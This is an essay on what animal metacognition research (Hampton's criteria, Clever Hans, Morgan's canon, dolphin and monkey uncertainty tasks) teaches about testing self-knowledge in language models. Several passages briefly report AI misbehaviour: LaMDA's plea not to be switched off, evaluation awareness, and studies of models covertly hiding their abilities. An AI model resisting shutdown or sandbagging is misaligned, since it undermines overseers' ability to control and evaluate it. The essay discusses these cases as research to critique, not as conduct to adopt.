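# Lessons from animal metacognition research for testing self-knowledge in language models

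## What self-monitoring is and how it is tested without relying on words

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to guide behaviour. Psychologists first studied it in people, who can report that a name is on the tip of their tongue or that they are only guessing. From the mid-1990s, comparative psychologists looked for it in dolphins, monkeys, apes, rats and pigeons, and since about 2023 a growing number of researchers have looked for it in language models. Animals cannot describe their own states, and language models produce fluent descriptions of inner states whether or not they have them, so the evidence in both cases has to come from what the subject does rather than what it says about itself.

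Robert Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), gives the example of a student who skips the exam questions she is unsure of and returns to them after answering the others. She may be using self-knowledge, checking her memory and finding nothing useful there, or she may simply be skipping every question that runs to more than three lines. If the long questions are also the hard ones, the length rule will serve her nearly as well, and a stranger could apply it for her. A test of self-knowledge therefore has to show that her skipping depends on a check of memory and not on how hard the questions look.

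Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, asks four things of any laboratory demonstration of metacognition:

1. There is a primary behaviour, such as answering a question, that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency.
2. Success at it varies. A student who gets everything right leaves nothing for her skipping to correlate with.
3. There is a secondary behaviour, such as skipping, from which the observer can infer monitoring or control.
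4. The experimenter measures whether the two go together. Were the skipped questions in fact the ones she could not answer?

Hampton adds that the correlation in the last item is most informative when the experimenter controls what the subject knows. For example, a teacher could leave one topic out of the course and see whether the student skips the questions on it.

Self-monitoring can be tested through behaviour, without language. Subias, Katsu and Yamada sort most animal studies by the secondary behaviour they use in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024): avoiding a hard problem, looking for missing information, or betting that an answer was right. In a typical memory test, the animal can take the test and win a large reward if it is correct, or decline and get a small guaranteed reward. Templer, Brown and Hampton suggest in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the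 order of events* (2018) that declining may serve the same function for a monkey as saying "I do not remember" does for a person.

### Public cues and private signals

A subject can meet all four criteria without revealing how it does so. Hampton illustrates this with two questions put to a psychologist. A colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. To answer, she has to try to retrieve the title and see whether anything comes. Then a friend asks whether she could answer a question about psychology from his six-year-old. She is confident that she could, and probably right, but she has retrieved nothing because she hasn't heard the question yet. She relies on her training, her past success with such questions and what she knows about six-year-olds. The friend knows all of this too, so he could predict her success about as well as she could, but he could only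 guess whether she remembers the Skinner title.

A public cue is information that an onlooker could use as well as the subject can. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) defines a private signal as one that only the thinker can detect. The outcome of the subject's own attempt to remember something is an example. This distinction suggests giving an onlooker the same outside evidence as the subject and comparing how well each predicts the subject's successes. If the onlooker predicts them equally well, the behaviour gives no reason to suppose that the subject uses a private signal. If the subject predicts them better, it has what psychologists and philosophers call privileged access.

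Relying on public cues can be sensible, as when a student gives more time to the longest chapters. Subias and colleagues point out that people may also use external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so the presence of a cue in an experiment does not automatically rule out metacognition. But when a cue is present, researchers cannot confidently infer that the subject used anything more than the cue.

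### Four candidate mechanisms

Hampton describes four ways a subject might come to decline the right trials. He does not think the list is complete, but it works well as a checklist.

Environmental cues to difficulty are nearly always present. Similar pictures are harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones, and memories are worse after long delays. An animal that has earned little after long delays can learn to decline whenever the delay is long. Even a stray noise or an itch could become such a cue if it regularly spoils performance. To control for these cues, experimenters use a transfer test. They change the stimuli or the task and check whether the animal declines correctly before it has had time to learn the new cues.

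Behavioural cues are ones the subject produces itself. Monkeys that do not know an answer often look back and forth between the options, and wrong responses tend to be slow. The animal may hesitate just because it has no response ready, without knowing that it is unsure. But it can learn that hesitation goes with failure, and decline the test when it hesitates. An observer timing the animal could use the same cue, so Hampton counts it as public. He describes a related case from early memory research, in which some animals "remembered" which door hid food by keeping their bodies pointed at it. Experimenters can largely remove behavioural cues by having the animal decide whether to take the test before they show it.

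Response competition can explain why an animal declines hard trials without assuming that it uses any cue for difficulty. In many experiments, the options to answer and to decline appear together, and the animal can choose only one. Hampton compares this to a rat searching for food in a maze. A rat that knows where the food is runs straight to it and so explores little, while a rat that doesn't know explores more because no stronger response gets in the way. Similarly, an animal may decline hard trials because it has no strong tendency to give any particular answer. Experimenters can remove this direct competition by offering the option to decline before or after the option to answer.

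The remaining candidate is introspection, in which the subject declines because of a private signal about its own state, perhaps a weak memory or a failed retrieval. Hampton allows that this signal could be a bare flag that marks a memory as present but carries none of its content, or a richer process such as recalling the moment of study. He also does not assume that private signals need special laws of learning. An animal might learn to associate a weak memory with declining just as it would associate a light with food. A response learned by association can therefore still be introspective if a private signal controls it.

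No one can directly observe the private signal in an animal's behaviour, so Hampton thinks researchers can conclude that an animal is introspecting only by ruling out the other three explanations. This demanding standard reflects psychology's long-standing preference for simpler explanations, known as Morgan's canon. In 2009, Hampton rated seven experiments, beginning with a 1995 study of a dolphin. Introspection could explain all seven, but he judged each of the other explanations excluded or unlikely only in his own study of rhesus monkeys. Ten years later, he wrote that some monkey metacognition appears to be introspective.

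### Accuracy on chosen and forced tests

The fourth criterion is hard to check because when a subject skips a question, nobody learns whether it would have answered correctly. Experimenters therefore remove the option to decline on some trials. These forced trials measure the subject's accuracy across all tests, including those it would have declined. If the subject declines tests it would fail, it should be more accurate on the tests it chooses to take than on the forced ones.

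An invented example shows what we can and cannot infer from the gap. A subject takes 200 two-choice memory tests, 100 after a short delay and 100 after a long one. It remembers the answer on 90 of the short-delay tests and 30 of the long-delay ones. It is always right when it remembers, and when it has forgotten, it guesses and is right half the time. Three such subjects each decline 80 tests, and each uses a different rule to choose which ones.

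| Rule for declining | Accuracy, short delay | Accuracy, long delay | Accuracy, all tests taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every test forced | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Declines 40 tests at random after each delay | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Declines 80 long-delay tests, picked at random | 95% | 65% | 90% |
| Declines whenever it has forgotten | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The subject that declines at random shows no gap between its chosen and forced scores. The subject that declines based on the delay gains ten points overall without consulting its memory, because it takes fewer hard tests. That advantage disappears when we compare chosen and forced tests at the same delay. Only the subject that declines when it has forgotten beats its forced score at each delay, by 5 points after the short one and 35 after the long one. Researchers therefore look for both the gap and the rate of declining to increase with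 difficulty.

Even the bottom row does not establish introspection. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, explains a model that J. David Smith and colleagues published in 2008 to make this point. In the model, the reward for declining gives that response a low, constant strength. The strength of the primary response varies with the stimulus or, in a memory task, fades with the memory. The animal makes whichever response is stronger, so it answers when the memory is fresh and declines when the memory has faded far enough. Because faded memories also produce errors, the animal ends up avoiding tests it would have failed. Simulations of this model produce both the rising rate of declining and the widening gap, though nothing in the model evaluates the memory.

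Crystal, whose own laboratory had reported the double pattern in rats, concluded that the pattern could no longer count as proof. He argues that separating the responses in time does not fully solve the problem, because the model also reproduces the results of Hampton's monkeys, which had to choose before they saw the test. The gap is still worth measuring, because a subject that has room to improve but shows no gap is probably not using information about its own memory. A gap that remains when difficulty is held equal is at least evidence that the obvious public cues do not explain it.

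### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units in layers, with connections whose strengths change during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers usually build one. In pre-training, they train the network on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The result is a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and this shapes both how it answers and how it describes itself. Given a prompt, the network computes a long series of internal numbers, called activations, and uses them to calculate a probability for each possible next token.

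The probabilities can be used to measure uncertainty. On a question with four options, the distribution is sharply peaked if a model gives one option a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, and flat if it gives each option 25%. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, where p is the probability of each, and is about 0.24 bits for the peaked distribution and 2 bits for the flat one.

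Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish between confidence inferred from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and confidence the model states in words. The probabilities generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does. They call this ability to separate answers metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration, by contrast, is the match between average confidence and average accuracy, and it can be perfect even when sensitivity is absent. For example, a student who is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but her reports don't indicate which answers are wrong.

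Steyvers and Peters treat the model's probabilities as implicit signs of metacognition, much as psychologists treat the time a rat will wait for its reward as a sign of confidence. The comparison is helpful but seems to credit the model with too much, because waiting is something the rat does, while the entropy is computed by the researcher. A flat distribution shows that the model is in an uncertain state. Hampton's third criterion also requires that this state cause the model to do something separate, such as declining to answer.

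The same caution applies to probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether some information is present. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that models often contain information that predicts their own success but fail to act on it. Stated confidence has a different weakness. Steyvers and Peters suggest that post-training may discourage expressions of doubt because the people who rate answers dislike them, in which case a confident tone would reflect the raters' preferences.

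The word "private" is also harder to apply to a neural network, because a researcher with access to the activations can inspect states that no one could see by watching a monkey. For a model, the useful comparison is with an observer, either a person or another model, that has the same prompt and record of past answers but no access to the activations. The test is whether the first model can predict its own success better than that observer can. Liu and colleagues find mixed evidence for such abilities and no agreed definition of metacognition. Many papers use the word for any model that rereads and revises its output, a much looser standard than Hampton's criteria.

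### Three kinds of self-knowledge

The self-knowledge discussed so far is knowledge of what one knows, such as whether an answer is right or a memory is present. A subject might also know what it is. For an animal, this could mean telling its own body from another's, and for a model, recognising its own text or correctly stating that it is a language model. A subject might also know what situation it is in, as a model does when it can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

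Writers on AI often combine the last two under the term "situational awareness". *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) applies the term to a model that knows facts about itself, draws inferences about its situation and acts on them. The parts are better kept separate, because the evidence for each can fail in a different way. A model may correctly describe itself as a language model because its training text contained many such statements. *Taken out of context* (2023) lists several ways this can happen, including training on other models' output and on transcripts of people questioning models about themselves. Such information is public, and even if accurate, it would not help the model identify which of its answers are wrong.

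All three kinds of test measure whether behaviour depends on information about the subject's own state or situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says that researchers can test situational awareness through behaviour and should not confuse it with awareness as philosophers and psychologists use the word. In animal research, Hampton says that introspection is closely linked to consciousness in people but might not require it, and Subias and colleagues say the link between metacognition and conscious awareness is still open to debate. None of these tests shows whether the subject has any experience. Even if a monkey declined every test it was going to fail, relying only on a private signal, we would not know whether being unsure feels like anything to it.

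## Clever Hans, Morgan's canon and the preference for simpler explanations

Hampton accepts introspection as an explanation only after ruling out the others. Psychologists learned some of that caution from the case of Hans, a horse that a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans appeared to read, add, spell, recognise musical notes and know the calendar, and he gave most of his answers by tapping a foot. The psychologist Carl Stumpf had looked for deliberate tricks and found none, and observers could not agree on an explanation.

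Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that settled whether the horse could read and add. Pfungst's main control was to compare trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which no one present was supposed to know it. To test reading, he showed Hans numbered cards that only the horse could see. Hans tapped the right number on 8% of these 49 tests, but on 98% of the 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the two men repeated each test knowing the answer, he got 29 out of 31.

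Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't, a precaution that earlier investigators had neglected. If he had run all the trials with an uninformed questioner together, von Osten's supporters could have said that Hans was tired or that the strange procedure had confused him. Alternating the trials made tiredness an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to come and go with every other question.

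The calendar questions show how easily such a control can fail. Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates when the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, knew the days for those 4 dates. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out, Hans failed.

These results ruled out the abilities that von Osten claimed for Hans, but they did not show what the horse was doing instead. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear his unspoken questions, and he had evidence from his own tests. When he blocked the supposed sound, Hans got 19 of 20 tests wrong, and when he let it through, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated the tests and found that Hans sometimes answered correctly when he supposedly could not hear. Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all, even silently. Pfungst concluded that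 von Osten had unknowingly produced the results he expected.

Next, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand where the horse could hear him but not see him. Hans gave two correct answers in the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and got 89% right in the 56 tests in which he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort from them could not explain the difference. The size of the blinders mattered because with the small ones von Osten had first allowed, nobody could tell in 39 of the 108 tests whether Hans had managed to peer round the edge. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as trials without sight, and by that count Hans was right slightly more than half the time without seeing anyone.

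Pfungst eventually found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Hans answered wrongly when Pfungst suppressed the movement, and Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making it deliberately. Observers with stopwatches confirmed that, for two of the questioners, the jerk usually came before Hans drew back his foot, though the timings for von Osten were much less clear.

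The head movement was a public cue, but people who did not know what to look for never noticed it, however closely they watched. Experimenters therefore can't rule out public cues just because they can't think of any. Using an uninformed questioner was such a good control because it removed every cue that depended on his knowing the answer, including ones nobody had thought of. The blinders then narrowed down the kind of cue.

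### Morgan's argument for the canon

Ten years before these experiments, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one. This rule against overestimating animals is known as Morgan's canon. By "higher" he meant later in psychological evolution and development. Reasoning is higher on this scale than learning by trial and error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Morgan's own dog, which could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, but someone who saw only the finished trick might think it understood latches.

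Many later writers have treated the canon as a version of Ockham's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations. Morgan did not. He thought it would often be simpler to say that an animal had reasoned its way to a solution, just as a person might, and he denied that this made it true. A sudden crack in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation for the canyon of the Colorado than ages of erosion, but it would be wrong. His own argument for the canon relies on evolution:

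1. The only mind that anyone can observe directly is their own. We therefore have to interpret animals in terms of human mental processes, and the problem is to decide which of those processes they have.
2. Evolution has made minds diverge, as it has made bodies diverge. A dog might surpass us in one faculty, fall short in another and lack a third entirely.
3. Higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so an animal may be at a stage where it has the lower faculty and not yet the higher one.
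4. We should therefore not assume that an animal has a higher faculty until we have good reason to think so.

Morgan saw that an opponent might reject the third premise. He replied that the opponent would then have to credit every animal, down to the amoeba, with some reduced version of each human faculty, or believe that the higher faculties did not arise by natural evolution.

Even if we accept all the premises, they seem to show only that we shouldn't assume the dog can reason, while the canon requires us to conclude that it can't. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, say that philosophers have generally thought the argument fatally flawed, a view they reject. In their view, Morgan also assumed that any organism with a higher faculty has the lower one too, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. The lower faculty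 is then present whether or not the animal has the higher one. If the lower faculty is enough to produce the behaviour, the higher one would have added nothing there, so the behaviour gives us no reason to think that the higher one evolved.

That is a better argument, but it holds only for the behaviour in question. A faculty that evolved for one use may later serve another. If monkeys evolved the ability to check their memories because it helped them find food, for example, they might also use it in a laboratory test that a simpler rule would have solved just as well.

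Morgan added that the canon does not exclude a higher explanation if we already have independent evidence that the animal has the higher process. Suppose one experiment shows, with every reasonable control in place, that monkeys can monitor their memories. In a second experiment with weaker controls, we could then take monitoring seriously as an explanation even if a learned cue could also explain the results. The second experiment would add little evidence for monitoring, but the canon would no longer favor the learned cue.

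### Whether there should be a default

*Against Morgan's Canon*, by the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, argues that comparative psychologists would be better off without the canon. Fitzpatrick points out that researchers use it in different ways and often fail to notice the difference. Some take it to mean that when two explanations fit the data, we should accept the lower one, while others take it to mean only that we should not yet accept the higher one.

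Fitzpatrick's example of the stronger reading comes from research on metacognition. In 2008, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that the animal experiments could all be explained without supposing that the animals represented their own mental states. He concluded, provisionally, that animals have no metacognition. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism". If the evidence does not distinguish between two explanations, he says, we should remain neutral. People tend to overestimate animals, which is a reason to be careful but isn't evidence that any particular animal lacks an ability.

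Carruthers also defended his default by arguing that metacognition is so demanding that it is probably rare in nature, which would make the lower explanation more likely before anyone ran an experiment. Fitzpatrick agrees that this reasoning can work, and it probably does for fruit flies, whose brains are tiny. But he thinks we know too little about how common metacognition is to apply the argument in general, and it is weakest for nonhuman primates, which are closely related to humans, who certainly have metacognition. The estimate has to be based on what we know about each species, so it might differ between a monkey and a pigeon.

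Simplicity does not clearly favour the lower explanation either, because it can be measured in several ways. An associative explanation uses simpler processes, but it may need more assumptions about what the animal has already learned. If a monkey declines correctly in six different tasks, the associative explanation may need a separate history of rewards for each, while a single ability to check its memory would explain all six. Fitzpatrick reports that Elliott Sober suspects that whenever an appeal to simplicity seems legitimate in science, some other consideration justifies it.

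Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal have also argued that shared ancestry can make the richer explanation the simpler one. Suppose humans and chimpanzees behave alike, and humans do so through some higher process. If chimpanzees use the same process, it need only have evolved once, in a common ancestor, whereas two different mechanisms would have had to evolve independently. The shared process requires fewer evolutionary changes, so by that measure we should prefer the hypothesis that chimpanzees have it too.

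This argument depends on what the lower mechanism is. If chimpanzees had to evolve it separately, the count is two changes against one. But most associative accounts of metacognition rely on ordinary learning, which the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* describes as present in nearly all vertebrates, so the common ancestor would already have had it. The higher process would then have evolved once on either hypothesis, in the common ancestor or later in the human line alone, and the count would be tied. Shared ancestry therefore means that metacognition in monkeys or apes is not far-fetched, but it does little to show that they have it.

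Fitzpatrick also objects to the weaker reading, on which we only withhold belief in the higher explanation, because he thinks it still makes us cautious about only one kind of explanation. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists accepted that conditioning explained all animal behaviour, largely because they were afraid of treating animals as human, and they too should have asked for more evidence. Bold hypotheses can also take a long time to prove. Karl von Frisch worked for decades before he could show that honeybees tell each other where food is, and throughout that time critics could have said that the bees were just following a scent.

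Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with a principle he calls Evidentialism, under which we should not endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence gives us reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The evidence can include facts about the animal's brain, way of life and relatives as well as its behaviour. Dacey (2018), in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, contrasts Evidentialism with a compromise in which researchers keep a default but choose it case by case, and he sides with Evidentialism.

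The choice between these views makes little difference to the design of an experiment, since all of them require a test on which the rival explanations predict different results. It matters when the results are inconclusive. Under the canon, a sceptic only has to describe an associative mechanism that could have produced the behaviour. Under Evidentialism, the sceptic also has to give some reason to think that it did, for instance by showing that the animal had the chance to learn the cue. This is easy to show in most metacognition experiments, because the experimenters have trained the animals with food for many trials. Learned cues are therefore a serious possibility in these experiments whatever one thinks of Morgan's canon.

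### Missing an ability that is there

Hans is the standard warning against crediting a subject with too much. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), pair it with a case in which psychologists credited animals with too little. To test whether dogs can keep track of a hidden object, experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container to a new hiding place and left the reward there, out of the dog's sight. They then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to look in the right place, so the experimenters concluded that they could not track an object they couldn't see. Later work showed that the container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the reward. Studies using other tasks now suggest that dogs do understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

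Voudouris and colleagues give a parallel from language models, which used to do badly at arithmetic with large numbers. Much of the trouble came from how the software divided numbers into tokens, though one might have concluded that the models could not reason about quantities. If the software splits 1234567 into groups of three digits from the left, for example, the result is 123, 456 and 7, which do not correspond to millions, thousands and units. Grouping from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, which do. When researchers had the digits grouped from the right, the models' arithmetic improved greatly, so the models had been able to do more than the original test revealed.

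AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake. Neural networks can identify objects in photographs about as accurately as people, and sometimes more accurately, so some researchers supposed that the networks recognise objects in a similar way. But changes to an image too small for a person to see can make the networks fail. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the networks rely largely on superficial features such as texture.

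Both kinds of error could easily occur in tests of self-knowledge. A model might decline the right questions because they contain long words, or it might fail to decline them because it misunderstood the answer format. Controlling for word length would not rule out the misunderstanding. Experimenters can check for it by including questions that any subject that understood the task would decline, such as one with a crucial part missing. If the model answers those too, its failure to decline other questions may be weak evidence about whether it can monitor itself.

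### What the canon means for a language model

Morgan doubted that his methods would work for minds very unlike ours. He imagined a thinking chronometer that tried to understand other timepieces by comparing them with itself. It could draw reasonable conclusions about other chronometers and about simpler timepieces built on the same principles. But if it opened a kitchen clock and found weights and a pendulum instead of a spring and a balance wheel, it would refuse to give an opinion. Morgan compared insects to the kitchen clock, and he restricted his book to the higher vertebrates because he thought insects' nervous systems were so different from ours.

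A language model is further from us than an insect is, and Morgan's argument for the canon does not apply to it because a model has no place on a scale of psychological evolution. We have no reason to assume that its more complex processes grew out of simpler ones in the order that ours did, or that a model with a "higher" ability must also have the "lower" one. Shared ancestry also gives us no reason to attribute human abilities to language models, because we have no common ancestor with them from which both could have inherited an ability.

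The need to compare specific explanations does carry over to language models, but the explanations are different. In monkeys, the main alternative to self-monitoring is a history of food rewards, whereas in language models it is the reproduction of human text about minds and tests. Training text contains many examples of people saying that they are unsure, usually about the kinds of question that people find hard. It also contains exams, psychology textbooks and papers about metacognition. A model could learn from this text when people typically express doubt, and express doubt at the same points without using any information about its own state. Post-training can add something closer to a history of food rewards if raters prefer the model to be cautious about certain topics.

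The text-based explanation is not obviously simpler than self-monitoring. Reproducing what people would say about their own uncertainty, across every subject they write about, may require a lot of complex processing. If a model already assigns probabilities to its answers, it might be easier for it to use them to decide when to decline. This is another reason to avoid a fixed default. Researchers should take the text-based explanation seriously because we know that models learn from human text, not because it is "lower".

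### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a version of this difficulty, which they call the gaming problem, in a 2023 essay about sentience, the capacity to have feelings. They say gaming occurs when a system without feelings uses human-generated training data to imitate the behaviour that persuades people it has them (reprinted in YFile, 2023, the news site of York University in Toronto). The system does not need to intend to deceive. Their example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that produced a plea not to be switched off. When a person expresses a fear of death, we have good evidence that they are afraid. The same words from LaMDA are much weaker evidence, because its training data included discussions of what an AI would have to do to convince people that it was sentient.

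In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch says he thinks animals differ from AI because many of them have nervous systems quite similar to ours and evolved as we did, so it is reasonable to infer that similar behaviour has similar causes. One could add that a monkey that behaves as if it is checking its memory cannot have learned to do so from a written description.

The problem also affects tests of self-knowledge that don't ask about feelings. A model that says "I'm not sure about this one" before a hard question may be imitating what people say. But human text contains a lot of information about which questions people find hard, and much less about which questions this particular model will get wrong. These can be very different questions, as the arithmetic example shows. If a model declined the questions that people find hard, we would have little reason to think it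 was monitoring itself. Imitation of human doubt would be a poor explanation, however, for a model that declined questions that were easy for people but that it was going to get wrong.

Even this test can be gamed. Language models train on many published articles about the mistakes that earlier models made. A model could learn from these articles that systems like itself tend to struggle with certain tasks, which would again be a public cue. The most useful questions are therefore those on which similar models differ, because general knowledge about language models would not be enough to predict which questions this model will get wrong.

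Another response is to look inside the system. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* recommends looking for computational signs of sentience beneath surface behaviour, where the system cannot game them. It adds that researchers do not yet have enough access to the inner workings of language models to find these signs reliably. Testing for self-monitoring is less demanding because researchers don't need to know which computations go with feeling.

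### The lesson of the ape-language studies

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, worry in *Lessons from a Chimp* that some AI researchers are repeating the mistakes of psychologists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper is about studies of whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, but its points about evidence apply just as well to tests of self-knowledge.

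The best-known ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee that learned to use 132 signs in her first few years of training. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase for a new object. With enough signing, however, some combinations were bound to look clever. The researchers had not worked out how often two signs would fit a situation by chance, and they tended to write down the most impressive examples.

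Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast and raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's interactions with the trainers and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the signs they hoped to see, much as the questioners had prompted Hans. (Pfungst tested whether the questioner's breathing affected Hans and found that it made no difference, although Summerfield and colleagues say that Hans's cue was a breath.) Terrace also proposed a more mundane explanation, that Nim had learned he would eventually get what he wanted if he kept signing for it. In his longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

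Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in AI research: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear account of what would count as evidence, and language that assumes the conclusion. In one study they discuss, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to certain questions and found that it did. Since models tend to follow instructions, this result provides little evidence about whether a model would hide its abilities on its own initiative. A test of self-knowledge can go wrong in the same way. If researchers prompt a model to express doubt about difficult questions, its doubts may show only that it can recognise a difficult question.

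The comparison is a criticism of methods, and Summerfield and colleagues say that the behaviour they discuss could still be real. They recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurs and in what circumstances, alongside any examples. Terrace's work was persuasive because he counted everything Nim did and had a specific alternative explanation to compare with the counts.

### Language models as experimental subjects

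The greatest disadvantage of a language model as a subject is that it is not naive. An experimenter can choose a monkey that has never seen a touchscreen and record every reward it receives. A model has already been trained on more text than anyone could read, and that text may include the test the experimenter plans to use. This makes transfer tests harder to carry out. Pictures that the experimenter has just made are new to a monkey, but a task that seems new may have appeared many times in the model's training text in a different form.

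It can also be unclear who the subject is. As Summerfield and colleagues emphasise, a model does nothing until someone prompts it, and different prompts can make it play very different roles. A model playing a cautious doctor might decline more questions than the same model playing a game-show contestant, in which case the rate of declining would reflect the role. The experimenter has to vary the prompt and check whether the model still declines the questions it would have got wrong.

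Experimenters can repeat a trial with a language model from exactly the same starting point, which they can't do with an animal. When Pfungst asked Hans the same question twice, the horse had already answered once and perhaps been rewarded with a piece of carrot before the second attempt. A model remembers nothing of an earlier attempt unless the researcher includes it in the prompt, so the researcher can change a single word and compare the answers, knowing that fatigue and practice can't explain any difference. Models often choose their words partly at random, so the researcher may need to run each version many times.

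An animal has to learn what the option to decline does, usually over many rewarded trials, and each trial is also a chance to learn which stimuli to avoid. Researchers can instead tell a language model that it may decline and what it will score if it does. If they give no feedback, the model cannot learn during the experiment which questions it tends to get wrong. This removes one of the most persistent problems in the animal studies, though what the model learned before the experiment remains a problem. The instructions can also reveal what the researchers hope to see, as the questioner's head movements did to Hans.

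Pfungst could make Hans stop tapping by moving his own head, but he could not directly alter the horse's brain activity. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for a pattern that goes with wrong answers, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model declines to answer more or less often. If it does, and the change has not simply made the model worse at everything, they have evidence that the internal state influences the decision to decline.

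## The dolphin and the monkeys that could decline a hard trial

The first animal tested for metacognition was a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua. The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published the experiment in 1995, and Smith, Jackson and Church (2019) return to it in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, after more than two decades of argument. Natua heard one tone on each trial. Half the time it was a high tone of 2,100 Hz, and half the time a lower one, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. He earned fish by pressing one paddle for the high tone and another for any lower tone. The lowest tones were nearly ten semitones below the high one and easy to identify, but a tone of 2,099 Hz is almost the same as the high tone.

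After Natua learned to use the two paddles, the experimenters added a third. Pressing it earned no fish but replaced the trial with an easy one, which was a 1,200 Hz tone according to Hampton. Natua could therefore earn fish fastest by answering when the tone was clearly low and pressing the third paddle when it was close to 2,100 Hz.

The dolphin did roughly this. He rarely declined low tones. As the pitch rose, he gradually shifted from the "low" paddle to the "high" paddle, choosing "high" more often than "low" above about 2,080 Hz. He declined most often near 2,085 Hz, little more than a tenth of a semitone below the high tone.

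Natua also behaved differently on the hard trials. He sometimes swam slowly towards the paddles, waggled his head or moved his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch rated these behaviours, and the ratings largely reflected a single factor of hesitation and wavering. This factor varied with pitch in the same way as his use of the third paddle.

### The monkeys' version

Smith's group then gave rhesus monkeys a similar task with pictures. A box on a computer screen contained lit pixels, and the monkey moved a cursor to one symbol if the pixels were sparse and to another if they were dense. Boxes near the boundary between sparse and dense were hard to classify. A correct answer earned food, and a wrong one led to a time-out during which the monkey could earn nothing. Choosing a third symbol skipped to the next trial, with neither food nor a time-out.

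The monkeys declined most often near the boundary. To illustrate the typical pattern, Smith's group later simulated an animal judging 41 density levels, with the boundary at level 21 and about as much perceptual error as the real monkeys showed. The settings of the simulation imply these choices for sparse boxes:

| Density of the box | Answers "sparse" | Answers "dense" | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
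| Level 1 (easiest) | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Level 11 | 76% | 2% | 22% |
| Level 16 | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| Level 20 (hardest) | 28% | 20% | 52% |

The results for dense boxes mirror these. At the hardest level, the simulated animal declines about half the boxes and still gets 41% of the rest wrong, so declining helps but leaves many errors.

In *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*, Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004) described people and animals as performing nearly identically on tasks that let them decline hard trials. They argued that simple reactions to the stimulus could not explain the results and that the animals were probably using a higher-level decision process.

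### Why every explanation of the dolphin stays open

Natua met Hampton's four criteria for metacognition, but Hampton could not rule out any of his four candidate mechanisms. The hard tones were always near 2,100 Hz, so Natua could have relied on an environmental cue without noticing that he was unsure. He could have learned that tones in a certain range often led to errors, and pressed the third paddle whenever he heard one.

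Hampton suggests a transfer test that raises all the tones, with the high tone at 3,100 Hz and the lower ones from 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. The monkeys' task has the same weakness as Natua's, because density and difficulty are also correlated.

Smith and his co-authors reply that no known auditory system could treat tones around 2,085 Hz as a class of their own, between "low" and "high". Natua heard the tones about a minute apart, and a trainer interacted with him and fed him in between. The researchers compare him to a person in the shower who is unsure whether the phone is ringing. The person's uncertainty doesn't come from hearing a special kind of sound that might or might not be a phone.

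This is a good argument against the idea that Natua had learned a third category of tone, but he may not have needed one to use the third paddle. All three paddles were available at once. If a tone near the boundary only weakly prompted him to press either of the first two, he might have pressed the third because neither of the others competed strongly with it.

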